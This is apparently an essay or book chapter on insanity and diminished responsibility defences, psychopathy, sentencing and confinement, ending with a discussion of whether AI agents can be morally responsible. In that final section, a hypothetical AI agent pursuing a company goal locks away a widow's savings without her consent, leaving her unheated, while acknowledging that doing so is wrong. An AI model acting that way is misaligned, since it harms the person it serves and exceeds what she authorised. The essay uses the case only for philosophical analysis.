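One night in 2018 Jonathan Keal attacked his father, his mother and his 91-year-old grandmother with weapons including knives, scissors and a cricket bat. He apologised to his father while attacking him, and shouted to his mother that it was the devil and not him. Four psychiatrists agreed that he was psychotic and that he knew what he was physically doing. They split evenly on whether he knew it was wrong, and the jury convicted him of three attempted murders.

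Keal's barrister argued on appeal that Keal should have a defence if a delusion had made him believe he had no choice, even if he knew he was doing wrong. The Court of Appeal held that the M'Naghten rules excuse a lack of knowledge but not a lack of choice. In 1927, an English court had dismissed uncontrollable impulse as a "fantastic theory". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 2013 that the defence should cover loss of control, but the judges in Keal's case left that change to Parliament.

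Stephen Morse opposes loss-of-control defences partly because he doubts anyone can distinguish an impulse a person could not resist from one he did not resist. Brink replies that this is a problem of evidence that courts already face when they decide whether someone was unable to recognise a wrong or merely failed to.

The psychiatrists disagreed in this way about Keal's apologies. Dr Sandford thought they showed that Keal knew he was doing wrong, and pointed out that Keal had reconsidered when his father told him to stop. Dr O'Shea answered that a feeling of compulsion can come and go during a psychotic episode, so a man can be sorry for what he is doing and still be driven to do it. Under English law, even jurors who accepted all of Dr O'Shea's evidence about compulsion would have had to reject the insanity defence if they thought Keal knew he was doing wrong.

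### Against the law or against morality

The M'Naghten judges did not make clear whether "wrong" means illegal or immoral. The defendant in the English case *Regina v Windle* (1952) had killed his suicidal wife. He may have believed that he was ending her suffering, but he also said, "I suppose they will hang me for this." Lord Goddard held that "wrong" means contrary to law. Windle knew that killing her was illegal, so he had no defence.

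Later that year, in *Stapleton v The Queen*, the High Court of Australia refused to follow this ruling. Terence Stapleton had forced a taxi owner at gunpoint to drive him around the town of Katherine, and told him that "tonight blood will flow and I will go down in history". He then shot dead a policeman he hardly knew. The trial judge told the jury that "wrong" meant against the law. The High Court ordered a new trial, and held that the right question was whether Stapleton knew that his act was wrong by the ordinary principles of reasonable people.

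The Australian judges argued that the M'Naghten rules only restated older law, under which juries considered whether the prisoner could tell good from evil. One of their examples was James Hadfield, who shot at George III in 1800 because he wanted the state to execute him. His plan depended on his act being a capital crime, yet the judge directed the jury to acquit him. The High Court added that a vague awareness that other people might object is not enough for guilt if a disorder leaves the accused unable to reason about the matter with moderate calm.

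Canada's Supreme Court adopted a moral standard in 1990, in the case of two teenagers, Chaulk and Morrissette. They had broken into a house in Winnipeg and killed the man who lived there, believing they had the power to rule the world and that ordinary law did not apply to them. The jurors asked the trial judge whether knowing the law meant knowing that police and prison would follow, or knowing that the law applied to you. The judge repeated that "wrong" meant criminal, and the jury convicted them. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because someone may know that killing is a crime but be unable, through illness, to see that society would condemn the act.

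In an earlier case, a majority of the same court had objected that this is unfair to sane defendants, because a sane man who wrongly thinks society would approve of his crime goes to prison, while an insane man with the same belief goes free. The best answer is that the sane man could have corrected his mistake by thinking about it or asking someone. If a disorder prevented the insane man from doing this, he had less opportunity to avoid the crime, even though both made the same mistake.

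In Keal's case the Court of Appeal held that "wrong" means both illegal and wrong by the standards of reasonable ordinary people. A defendant must now prove that he did not know his act was wrong in either sense, so the test is no more generous than Lord Goddard's definition. The next table assumes that a mental disorder explains whatever the accused did not know.

| What the accused knew about his act | England | Australia and Canada |
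|---|---|---|
| It was illegal and society would condemn it | No defence | No defence |
| It was illegal, but not that society would condemn it | No defence | Defence |
| Society would condemn it, but not that it was illegal | No defence | No defence |
| Neither | Defence | Defence |

These courts test for what Levy would call knowledge *about* a community's morality. The man next door showed that he had this knowledge when he answered the widow's daughter, so he would have no insanity defence in any of the three countries.

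### Commands from God, the devil and a dog

England and the other two countries disagree only about people who know that an act is illegal but not that society would condemn it. The usual example is someone who believes God has ordered a killing. In New York in 1915, Judge Benjamin Cardozo imagined a mother who kills a child she loves because she believes God has appeared to her and commanded it. He thought it would be a mockery to say that she knew the act was wrong just because she knew the law against murder. This reasoning did not help the prisoner in the case, a priest called Hans Schmidt, who had admitted making up his claim that God commanded him to kill.

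Robert Serravo stabbed his wife in the back in Colorado in 1987. He believed that God had chosen him to build a sports complex where people would learn to achieve perfection, and that she stood in his way. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 1992 that society's moral standards determine what counts as "wrong". It treated a defendant's belief in a divine command as possible evidence that he could not apply those standards, rather than as a separate defence.

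Serravo told the police that an intruder had stabbed his wife, which suggests that he expected them to blame him. But he might have thought they would approve if they knew what God had told him, in which case he misjudged society's standard. Or he might have thought they would still condemn him and that God's authority outranked theirs. He would then have known society's standard and rejected it, as a dissenter does, and the Colorado test would give him a defence only if his illness had made him unable to apply that standard.

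Keal believed that he was acting for the devil. Dr Sandford testified that people widely regard the devil as evil, so a man who follows the devil's instructions must realise that they are wrong. On this reasoning, Keal would have had a better defence if he had thought that the instructions came from God. His barrister complained that a jury should not have to decide whether a defendant had the "right sort of delusion". The Court of Appeal denied that the defence depended on this, but any test of whether someone knew that he was doing wrong will sometimes depend on the content of his delusion. Under the Model Penal Code, a jury could excuse Keal whether he thought he was obeying God or the devil, provided that he was substantially unable to control what he did.

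Kansas, by contrast, has removed moral knowledge from the question of guilt. A defendant there can use mental illness to show that he lacked the intention the crime requires, but not that he failed to see it was wrong. James Kahler, who had killed four members of his family, argued that the US Constitution entitled him to a broader defence, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 2020 by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, compared a man who kills someone he believes to be a dog with a man who kills someone because he believes a dog ordered him to. Breyer thought neither man was to blame. Kansas could acquit the first because he never intended to kill a person, but it would have to convict the second, although he may be just as ill.

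### A private code or a disordered judgement

When Canada's Supreme Court adopted a moral standard in 1990, it gave two reasons why the standard would not excuse everyone who thinks his crime is right. A mental disorder must cause the accused's incapacity to know that the act was morally wrong, which excludes people who have simply reasoned away their scruples. And society sets the standard, so nobody escapes conviction by substituting his own moral code.

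The court applied these limits in 1994 in the case of a man called Oommen. He had shot a woman who was staying in his flat because he believed that she was part of a conspiracy to kill him and that her accomplices had surrounded the building. The trial judge convicted Oommen because he had a general ability to tell right from wrong. The Supreme Court held that to be criminally responsible he also needed the capacity to apply that ability rationally to what he was doing, and it upheld an order for a new trial.

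The court distinguished Oommen from psychopaths and from people who follow a deviant code. He shared society's view of killing, including its exception for self-defence, but his illness gave him false beliefs about the woman. If someone had convinced him there was no conspiracy, he would presumably have agreed that killing her was wrong. The thief who gave up his belief in property has made no such factual mistake. He knows who owned the £11,000 and what its loss did to her, and still thinks he was right to take it.

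The case of Elaine Campione tested this distinction. She drowned her two small daughters in Ontario in 2006, during a custody dispute. She had a history of mental illness, and her lawyers argued that she had believed the killings were right. The province's appeal court upheld her murder convictions in 2015. It held that sincerely believing a killing is just is not enough for an insanity defence, and that the disorder must also make the accused incapable of knowing that the act is wrong by society's standards. Some Canadian lawyers and psychiatrists fear that this approach treats people with delusions as if they merely had unusual morals.

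The worry is reasonable. Oommen's neighbours had not heard of the conspiracy, so he may well have known that they would call the killing murder. If that knowledge were enough to convict him, the 1994 decision would have little effect. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the question is whether the accused could judge, by society's standards, the situation he believed he was in. Society allows people to kill in self-defence, but it does not allow a mother to kill her children to keep them from their father, even if everything she believes about him is true. The Australian test can protect someone whose illness disrupted his reasoning without giving him false beliefs, but this reading would not.

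### Anders Breivik

On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, first with a bomb in Oslo and then in a shooting at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He admitted the killings but pleaded not guilty, claiming to be defending his country against a Muslim takeover. He knew that murder was illegal and expected other Norwegians to see him as a monster, so he would have had no insanity defence under the English rules, however ill he was.

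Norway used a different test. Anyone who was psychotic at the time of an act was exempt from punishment, even if the psychosis had not caused the act and the person knew it was wrong. Anders Breivik's criminal responsibility therefore depended on a diagnosis, and the court received two contradictory psychiatric reports. Synne Sørheim and Torgeir Husby diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. He claimed to belong to a secret order of Knights Templar with the authority to decide who should live and die, which they considered a delusion of grandeur. They also thought he invented words, which can be a symptom of schizophrenia. Agnar Aspaas and Terje Tørrissen concluded that he had a narcissistic personality disorder but was not psychotic.

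The prosecution asked the judges to send Breivik to psychiatric care. He wanted them to find him sane, because he did not want people to dismiss his politics as an illness. In August 2012 the five judges unanimously found him sane and sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which courts can extend.

The judges criticised Sørheim and Husby for not comparing Breivik's ideas with those of other right-wing extremists. Many people on far-right websites believed that Muslims were conspiring to take over Europe, and some of his strange vocabulary came from these circles. He also played down the Knights Templar during the trial, which suggested exaggeration rather than a fixed delusion. The judges added that his years of careful preparation were hard to reconcile with untreated schizophrenia.

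Comparing Breivik with other extremists helps show how he acquired his beliefs, since a man who has copied an idea from a website has probably not produced it through illness. The comparison does not justify the beliefs, and it is less reliable as a general test for delusion. A person can hold a common belief in a delusional way, and a moral reformer may be the first in her country to hold hers. Under such a test, a lone dissenter would be more likely than a member of a movement to be diagnosed with psychosis for views that were no less rational. This mistake was especially serious under the Norwegian rule, because the diagnosis alone determined whether the state could punish the accused.

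### Are psychopaths legally insane?

Psychopaths are not usually deluded, and most of them know what the law forbids. To use the insanity defence for one, a lawyer would first have to show a mental disease. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not list psychopathy as a separate disorder. The Model Penal Code also excludes from "mental disease or defect" any "abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct". This exclusion prevents the circular reasoning that Barbara Wootton complained of.

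Brink would drop this exclusion. He accepts that a court needs evidence of incapacity besides the crime itself, but thinks a long record of antisocial behaviour could be part of that evidence. However, the clause may not forbid this, because it excludes only disorders that appear solely in such behaviour. A psychiatrist who found shallow emotions and an inability to learn from punishment could argue that the defendant's disorder appears in more than his record. Brink also suggests that courts could count any serious incapacity of the relevant kind as a mental disease, in which case the missing diagnosis would not matter.

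The lawyer would then have to show that the disorder affected the defendant's understanding. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that the word "appreciate" makes this possible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Model Penal Code excuses people whose mental disease leaves them without substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct is wrongful.
2. Appreciating this takes more than knowing that other people call the conduct wrong.
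3. Psychopaths can state moral rules, but they lack the emotional response that gives those rules their meaning for other people.
4. So if psychopathy is a mental disease, psychopaths have a defence.

His evidence for the third step includes the priming experiments, but they do not settle whether the missing reaction is part of understanding a wrong. Lawyers also dispute the second step. Brink compares recognising that a wine is fine with appreciating it. Someone might recognise a fine wine without tasting it, but appreciating it seems to require having tasted it or knowing what makes it good. Brink doubts that the law should require appreciation, and thinks it is enough if a person can recognise crimes as wrong and perhaps see that some are worse than others.

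Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argue that nobody can properly know that an act is legally wrong without some moral understanding, and that psychopaths do not have enough of it. Brink answers that laws are conventions, so even someone who thought all rules were conventions could learn what the law forbids and rank crimes by the length of their sentences. Such a person could work out that emptying a bank account is more serious than parking across a driveway. This reply works well in states whose statutes refer to appreciating that conduct is *criminal*. But the Model Penal Code allows legislatures to write "wrongfulness" instead, and it is not clear that someone who can rank crimes only by their penalties appreciates what is wrong with any of them.

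To be excused under Canadian law, the accused must be incapable of "appreciating" the nature and quality of the act or of "knowing" that it is wrong. Lawyers for Kjeldsen, a murderer whom psychiatrists had described as a psychopath, relied on "appreciating", the more demanding verb. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a defendant who understands what he is doing and what will follow does not have a defence merely because he lacks remorse or feeling for his victim. On that reading, the man next door appreciated the theft if he understood that it would leave the widow cold and frightened, even if he did not care.

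Morse thinks the law should change to excuse severe psychopaths, because he counts their moral colour blindness as a failure of rationality. In *Are Psychopaths Legally Insane?* (2018), Anneli Jefferson and Katrina Sifferd argue more cautiously that even if psychopathy is a mental illness, a defendant must also show that it has damaged his moral understanding or self-control. Some psychopaths may have such impairments, but many do not, so the diagnosis alone cannot establish the defence. In *Psychopathy*, their introduction to the same journal issue, Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan describe a similar proposal to judge psychopaths individually, since those who stay out of prison may have better reasoning and self-control than those who do not.

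A court would therefore need evidence about the man next door himself. The prosecution would point out that he kept the transfers secret for a month, which is good evidence that he knew other people would object. That evidence would probably defeat an insanity defence in England. But it does not show whether he could appreciate why they would object, because a man who feared only prison would have been just as secretive.

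## Diminished responsibility, sentencing and confinement

A defendant who cannot prove insanity may still be less responsible than most people. English law recognises this in murder cases through diminished responsibility, a partial excuse that reduces murder to manslaughter. A judge has to pass a life sentence for murder but can choose the sentence for manslaughter. Scottish judges developed the defence from the late nineteenth century to save some killers from execution, and England adopted it in 1957 for the same reason.

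The man next door could not plead diminished responsibility to a charge of theft. Suppose instead that the widow had left him £11,000 in her will and he had crushed a fatal dose of her heart tablets into her tea.

### Four things to prove

Under section 2 of the *Homicide Act 1957*, which Parliament rewrote in 2009, he would have to prove that:

1. He had an abnormality of mental functioning.
2. It arose from a recognised medical condition.
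3. It substantially impaired his ability to understand the nature of his conduct, to form a rational judgment or to exercise self-control.
4. It explains the killing, because it caused him to kill or contributed significantly.

He has to show that each of these is more likely than not.

The second condition replaced a looser list of causes, which courts had stretched to reach verdicts they thought just. It excludes an amoralist or a dissenter who has no diagnosis, however strange his values are. A psychopath has a better chance of meeting it. *Diminished Responsibility* (Kennefick, 2025) reports a study of these pleas in which personality disorder was among the most common diagnoses, along with schizophrenia, depression and psychosis. In *Nicole Thomas v R* (National Archives), the prosecution argued that the defendant had a personality disorder rather than schizophrenia, but still accepted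 that she had a recognised medical condition. A 2013 judgment (National Archives) describes a severe personality disorder that doctors call dissocial, antisocial or psychopathic, and lists callous unconcern for others among its features.

In *R v Golds* (2016), the UK Supreme Court considered what "substantially" means in the third condition. Lawyers for Mark Golds, who had killed his partner, argued that any more than trivial impairment should be enough. The court held instead that the word means "important or weighty", as in a substantial salary. Someone who pleads diminished responsibility has killed with the intention to kill or do serious harm, so the court thought there should be a weighty reason to convict him of a lesser offence. The jury decides whether an impairment is weighty enough. In an earlier case, psychiatrists agreed that the defendant, Simcox, had a paranoid personality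 and found it harder than other people to control himself, but none would call the impairment substantial, and the jury convicted him of murder.

A condition can contribute to a killing without passing this test. Robert Brown prepared a grave in Windsor Great Park, hid a hammer in his daughter's bag and beat his estranged wife to death. A psychiatrist diagnosed an adjustment disorder caused by the stress of the divorce. The trial judge told the jury that any more than minimal impairment was enough, and they convicted Brown of manslaughter. The judge then decided that Brown's responsibility had still been substantial and sentenced him to 24 years. As the UK Supreme Court pointed out, nobody can know whether a correctly instructed jury would have reached the same verdict.

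### A psychopath who succeeded

The leading case on the older law, *Regina v Byrne* (1960), concerned a psychopath who had strangled and mutilated a young woman. His lawyers argued that he could not resist his violent sexual impulses. The trial judge in effect told the jury that this was not an abnormality of mind, but the appeal court held that the judge was wrong. Lord Parker explained that an abnormality could affect a person's perception, willpower, or ability to judge "whether an act is right or wrong". He admitted that science could not show whether a man *could not* resist an impulse or simply *did not*, and left juries to decide using common sense.

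The court substituted a conviction for manslaughter but left Byrne's life sentence in place, because he was still dangerous.

Byrne won because he seemed unable to control himself. His case is much less useful to someone who calmly plans a poisoning and cannot see why he shouldn't carry it out.

### Would the poisoner succeed today?

The poisoner chose the tablets because they would kill her, so he understood the nature of his conduct in the ordinary sense. His lawyer might still argue that he did not fully understand what he was doing to her. But psychiatrists seem reluctant to rely on a defendant's ability to understand the nature of his conduct. In a study Kennefick cites, 41.8 per cent of experts' reports mentioned this ability, and none relied on it alone.

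Seventy per cent of the reports mentioned self-control, but the poisoner's patience weakens any claim that his was impaired. A real patient who acts on whims might have a stronger case. Robert Hare describes a man who wanted to buy beer and robbed a petrol station rather than walk home for his wallet. If he had killed the attendant, a jury might well think that his self-control was substantially impaired.

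The poisoner's best defence is an impaired ability to form a rational judgment, an ability that 78.2 per cent of the reports mentioned. Careful planning does not rule out such impairment. Brennan, a young man obsessed with witchcraft and Satanist killings, wrote notes about the ritual murder he intended and then carried it out. A psychiatrist testified that a disordered mind can plan as well as a rational one, and nobody contradicted her. The Court of Appeal held that manslaughter was the only possible verdict.

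However, the 2009 list omits Lord Parker's words about right and wrong. The poisoner's lawyer could reply that courts still use *Byrne* to interpret the list, and that the Law Commission has said that rationality includes the ability to experience feelings. On this reading, a man who feels nothing for his victim lacks an ability he needs to judge rationally whether to kill her.

The prosecution could rely on *R v Conroy* (2017). Conroy, who had autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, strangled another resident of his home. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the thinking that led to the killing was rational, rather than whether the outcome was. The Court of Appeal upheld his murder conviction. The poisoner's thinking looks rational by this test, because he wanted money, compared methods and reduced the risk of discovery.

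The idealised psychopath's lawyer might argue that a decision to kill may be irrational if it gives the victim's life no weight, even if every step follows from the last. Similarly, a company's accounts are unreliable if they leave out its debts, even if the sums are right. This is the strongest argument for the idealised psychopath, but it works only if a medical condition makes him unable to give the victim's life any weight. It does not help the amoralist, who understands why other people give that life weight but chooses not to, or the dissenter, who gives it weight but reaches a different conclusion. Rejecting moral authority is therefore not enough for the defence, although it may be a symptom of a medical condition that is enough.

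### Scotland and Germany

Scotland treats personality disorder differently depending on whether the accused seeks an acquittal or a lesser conviction. Under the Criminal Procedure (Scotland) Act 1995, as amended in 2010, a mental disorder is grounds for acquittal if it left the accused unable to appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of their conduct. This defence is not available to anyone whose only disorder is a personality disorder that shows itself solely or mainly in abnormally aggressive or seriously irresponsible conduct.

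Scots law does not exclude psychopathic personality disorder from diminished responsibility. The courts excluded it in 2001, in *Galbraith*, but the Scottish Parliament later dropped the restriction on its law reformers' advice. This makes sense if legislators worried mainly about releasing dangerous people, since a court can still imprison someone it convicts of a lesser offence. Kennefick cites a study suggesting that a plea based on psychopathic disorder fails in practice unless the accused can connect part of the disorder to past abuse. The study looked at cases since *Galbraith*, so it may reflect the old exclusion.

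Germany applies one set of criteria to every offence. Under section 20 of its criminal code, a person acts without guilt if a serious mental disorder leaves them unable to see that their act is unlawful or to act on that understanding. If the disorder considerably reduces either ability, section 21 allows the judge to lower the sentence.

| | England | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences covered | Murder | Murder | All |
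| Ability that the disorder must impair | Understanding the conduct, rational judgment or self-control | Determining or controlling conduct | Seeing that the act is unlawful, or acting accordingly |
| Effect of the plea | Manslaughter | Culpable homicide | Same offence, but the judge may lower the sentence |

The German rule could help the man next door even with the original theft. But he knew the theft was illegal, so he would have to show that he found it unusually hard to obey the law. His month of careful transfers suggests that he could control himself.

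### Three offenders and one threshold

The German approach raises the question of whether the law should adjust punishment to each person's degree of responsibility or require only that it reach a threshold. Suppose three people, with responsibility of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, commit the same wrong, for which a fully responsible person deserves 20 years in prison. If desert is wrongdoing multiplied by responsibility, as in Brink's formula, they deserve 20, 12 and 8 years, and a graded scheme gives them those sentences. An all-or-nothing scheme with a threshold of 0.5 gives the first two 20 years each and acquits the third.

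| Responsibility | Graded sentence | Sentence with a threshold of 0.5 | Difference from what he deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | None |
| 0.6 | 12 years | 20 years | 8 years too many |
| 0.4 | 8 years | None | 8 years too few |

The second and third offenders differ by only 0.2, but under the threshold their sentences differ by 20 years. A partial defence reduces the problem. If everyone between 0.3 and 0.7 received 10 years, the second offender would serve two years too few and the third two years too many. Simcox was probably in the same position as the second offender under a strict threshold, since his moderate impairment did not change his conviction.

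Despite this, there is good reason to keep thresholds, because nobody can measure responsibility to one decimal place. If experts' estimates vary by 0.1 in either direction, an offender whose true score is 0.9 might receive 16, 18 or 20 years under a graded scheme, depending on whom the court appoints. With a threshold, he receives 20 years whichever expert testifies. That may be two years too many, but it treats him like others who are equally responsible. For someone at 0.5, however, the same uncertainty could mean 20 years or none, so this argument works only if few offenders are near the threshold.

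A graded scheme would also give almost every defendant a reason to claim some impairment, since each tenth of a point would take two years off his sentence. And a verdict has to mean something to people outside the courtroom. The victim's family can understand that a jury found someone guilty of murder, or of manslaughter because he was ill, but it is less clear what they would learn from a verdict that he was 60 per cent responsible.

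These reasons mostly support thresholds in verdicts, and judges can still adjust sentences. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that English judges take reduced culpability into account when sentencing for every offence except murder. Partial defences exist only for murder because the mandatory life sentence leaves the judge no other way to reflect reduced culpability.

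Some scholars want a partial excuse to be available for all crimes. Stephen Morse would base it on impaired rationality, to which he considers the capacity for empathy and guilt relevant, so the idealised psychopath might qualify even for theft. Kennefick would go further and include a person's circumstances, such as family life and culture. The man from the commune might then have a partial defence without any medical condition. But a jury would need to decide how his upbringing had affected his abilities, or the defence would partly excuse people just for having unusual beliefs.

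### Reform in England

The Law Commission is now reviewing the whole law of homicide. It has provisionally proposed dividing murder into two offences. Killing someone intentionally would be first-degree murder and carry the mandatory life sentence. Killing someone while intending only serious injury would be second-degree murder, and the judge could choose the sentence.

If the poisoner proved diminished responsibility, the verdict would be "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter, and the maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. The Law Commission might later change this label to "murder with diminished responsibility". Critics of the present law think that "manslaughter" is too mild a word for an intentional killing, and that it groups people like the poisoner with people who never meant to do serious harm. The Law Commission (2026) would not allow partial defences to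 second-degree murder. In those cases a judge could consider impairment when sentencing, which is closer to a graded scheme.

None of this is law yet. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*, the consultation on offences closed on 30 September 2026, and the Commission is analysing the responses. It expects to consult on defences and sentences for murder in summer 2027 and to publish its final report in 2028, after which the government will decide what to do. So the Commission has not yet proposed any change to the list of abilities, and the poisoner's lawyer would still have to argue under the 2009 wording.

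### When the same trait helps and harms

A psychopath's lack of concern for others may reduce his responsibility, but it also makes him more likely to hurt someone else. Byrne avoided a murder conviction because of his impulses, but was kept in prison for life because of them too. Godman and Jefferson note that courts often treat psychopathic traits as a reason for a longer sentence.

Suppose a judge thinks a psychopath is only 60 percent responsible and reduces his sentence from 20 years to 12, then adds eight years because he is dangerous. He will serve 20 years, the same as if the court had ignored his incapacity. This is consistent, because the reduction is based on what he deserves and the increase on what he might do. But if the judge also adds time because he showed no remorse, she needs to explain why the same incapacity makes him both less and more blameworthy. An attributionist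 such as Talbert could justify the extra time for lack of remorse, but would probably reject the reduction.

Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery tested how judges handle this conflict in an experiment published in *Science* in 2012. They asked 181 trial judges from 19 American states to read about a robber who had beaten a restaurant manager with a gun, causing brain damage. All the judges read expert testimony that he was a psychopath, and half also read testimony about the genes and brain processes that may cause psychopathy. The defence presented this evidence to some judges as a reason for leniency, and the prosecution presented it to others as a sign that he would remain dangerous.

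The judges who read the biological explanation gave him an average of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years from the others. They were also more likely to mention a mitigating factor (48 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent). But both average sentences were well above the roughly nine years that the judges said they usually gave for this offence. This suggests that the diagnosis lengthened the sentence and the explanation slightly shortened it. The effect of the diagnosis is less certain, because no judges sentenced the same robber without it, and his crime may have been worse than most.

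The reduction of 1.1 years, about 8 per cent, is hard to justify by the biology alone. Every trait has some basis in the brain, including kindness and greed, and the extra testimony did not show that this robber was any less able to see his victim's pain as a reason to stop. It may have made judges more willing to believe that he *could not* care rather than that he *would not*. If so, courts should ask for direct evidence of that incapacity instead of shortening the sentence because of a brain scan.

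### Confinement instead of punishment

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it is wrong to punish psychopaths like ordinary offenders, but that releasing them would be disastrous. He proposes that courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity, or return a similar verdict, and send them to secure institutions that specialise in managing and treating them. He expects this to protect prison guards and other inmates. It might also allow shorter sentences for non-psychopathic offenders, because they are less dangerous in the long term. Godman and Jefferson describe a similar plan by Morse, who would excuse severe psychopaths but confine them under civil law.

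The proposal depends on Sinnott-Armstrong's claim that psychopaths do not appreciate that their acts are wrong, which his priming experiments do not establish. It could also affect a great many prisoners, depending on where courts set the cut-off on the checklist.

A more serious problem is that the confinement might never end, so few defendants would want to be excused. A prison sentence is limited by what the offender did, whereas confinement for public safety can last as long as he seems dangerous. An ordinary thief might serve two years for taking the widow's savings, while the idealised psychopath, found not guilty of the same theft, might spend the rest of his life in a secure institution because nobody could guarantee that he would not steal again.

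Experience with similar laws makes this a realistic worry. Minnesota confines some sex offenders in treatment centres after they have served their sentences. By 2015 it held more than 700 people, and it had not fully discharged anyone in about twenty years. Confinement may change very little when it is called treatment. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany's preventive detention was really a punishment, partly because detainees lived in ordinary prisons and received little help to become less dangerous.

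Sinnott-Armstrong could compare confinement to quarantine. We isolate people with deadly infections without blaming them, and we owe them decent conditions and release as soon as they are safe. But dangerousness is harder to establish than infection, because a review board has to predict what someone will do outside an institution that gives him few chances to do harm. The state could limit the unfairness by confining only people who have committed serious violence, holding regular reviews, and making officials prove that each person is still dangerous. It could also release everyone after the longest sentence a responsible offender would have served for the same crime. That limit would be fairer to the man next door, but the state would sometimes have to release people Sinnott-Armstrong wants to keep confined.

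Much therefore depends on whether treatment works. Sinnott-Armstrong relies on a programme that the psychologist Michael Caldwell helped develop at the Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin. Staff there assess young offenders' behaviour every day and reward improvement quickly with new privileges. They try to avoid the usual cycle in which a boy defies staff, receives a harsher punishment and becomes more defiant.

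In 2006 Caldwell and his colleagues compared 56 young offenders from the programme with 85 who had received the usual treatment in juvenile institutions. All 141 had scored high on the youth version of the Psychopathy Checklist. In the two years after release, the usual-treatment group were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had not assigned the offenders to the two groups at random. They tried to correct for this statistically, though unmeasured differences could still explain part of the gap.

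The participants were also teenagers, whose characters may be easier to change. The evidence about adults is more mixed. A study of a Canadian therapeutic community from the 1960s and 1970s found that psychopaths who had taken part committed more violent crimes afterwards than similar men who had gone to prison. The Wisconsin results are therefore a good reason to treat young offenders early, but they give little support for telling adults that they will be released once treatment has worked.

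The programme's success also complicates the case for excusing its patients. It works by rewarding good behaviour, so the young people who improve can evidently control themselves when they have something to gain. But their improvement, like good behaviour under observation, does not show whether they can respond to a victim's suffering. They may become safe to live near without becoming any more responsible.

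## Whether artificial agents can be morally responsible

Suppose the widow had asked an AI agent for help instead of the man next door. The agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to produce text, connected to software that lets it carry out tasks such as making payments. A finance company runs it and has given it the goal of bringing money into an investment fund. Over a month the agent moves the widow's £11,000 into the fund, where she cannot withdraw it for five years, and her heating payment fails. Her daughter asks the agent whether it is wrong to lock away an old woman's savings without asking her. The agent replies that it is, and gives good reasons.

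The overseers of such an agent, meaning the people and organisations that train, deploy and supervise it, may well be to blame for what happened. Whether the agent itself could be to blame depends on whether it can respond to moral reasons, whether it can understand a demand, and whether its conduct expresses an attitude towards the widow. Philosophers disagreed over the same questions about the thieves.

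### Agency without responsibility

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent even if it has no mind. On their view, an agent is good if all its actions stay within a certain threshold, and evil if any of them crosses it. Véliz (*Moral zombies*, 2021) reports that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They mean much less by "accountable" than Watson does. The finance agent would be accountable in their sense because the transfers came from it, even if nobody could fairly blame it.

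Floridi and Sanders's proposal depends on being able to identify a moral agent without evaluating it. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. Tornadoes also do harm without human help, and nobody thinks they are moral agents. Floridi and Sanders could reply that a tornado does not change its methods when they fail, as the finance agent might. This difference helps overseers decide which program to correct or switch off. But it gives the widow no reason to resent the program, so it does not settle whether the program is morally responsible.

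### Does an agent need to feel pain?

Véliz's own argument begins with zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend without feeling any pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of what they do. She argues roughly as follows:

1. A morally responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
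2. To do that, it must understand what it is to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Nothing can understand this without having felt pain and pleasure.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not morally responsible.

The third step is the most important. A moral zombie might get off your foot if you told it that it was hurting you, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason. She does not think an agent must have felt the same pain to do so, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks an AI with no feelings could have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

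In support of her view, Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it. That claim is harder to defend now, because people can change what a language model does by typing an argument, for example that a customer needs her savings for heating. Véliz could answer that the argument affects the model only in the way an instruction would, but to show this she would have to rely on her claim about feeling.

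*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives the best objection to that claim. It divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as counting for or against an action, and changing one's decision accordingly. None of these seems to require feeling. An agent that feels nothing could learn that a failed heating payment leaves an old woman cold, that people badly want not to be cold, and that this counts against the transfer. Similarly, we know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its pain is like.

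Véliz can reply that we have at least felt pain of our own. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. But she asks why a little experience of pain should make the difference, when a person who has only been sad may still not understand depression. Véliz still needs to answer this question. The case of psychopaths does not answer it, because they can feel pain and may still fail to see another person's pain as a reason. Véliz accepts that feeling is not enough, and suggests that moral emotions such as guilt may also be necessary. Semler thinks psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or may have trouble governing themselves rationally, as Litton argued.

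Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, raises a different doubt. She adopts the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's condition that a responsible agent must have enough control to choose between its options. A system might represent complex moral judgements without being able to act on them. This is a serious problem for a model that only answers questions, but less so for an agent that can move £11,000.

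### Testing a commitment

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also deny that moral agency requires feeling. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that persons have a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them, and act *from* them instead of merely in accordance with them. Someone who keeps a truce only until he is strong enough to break it acts in accordance with its terms but not from them.

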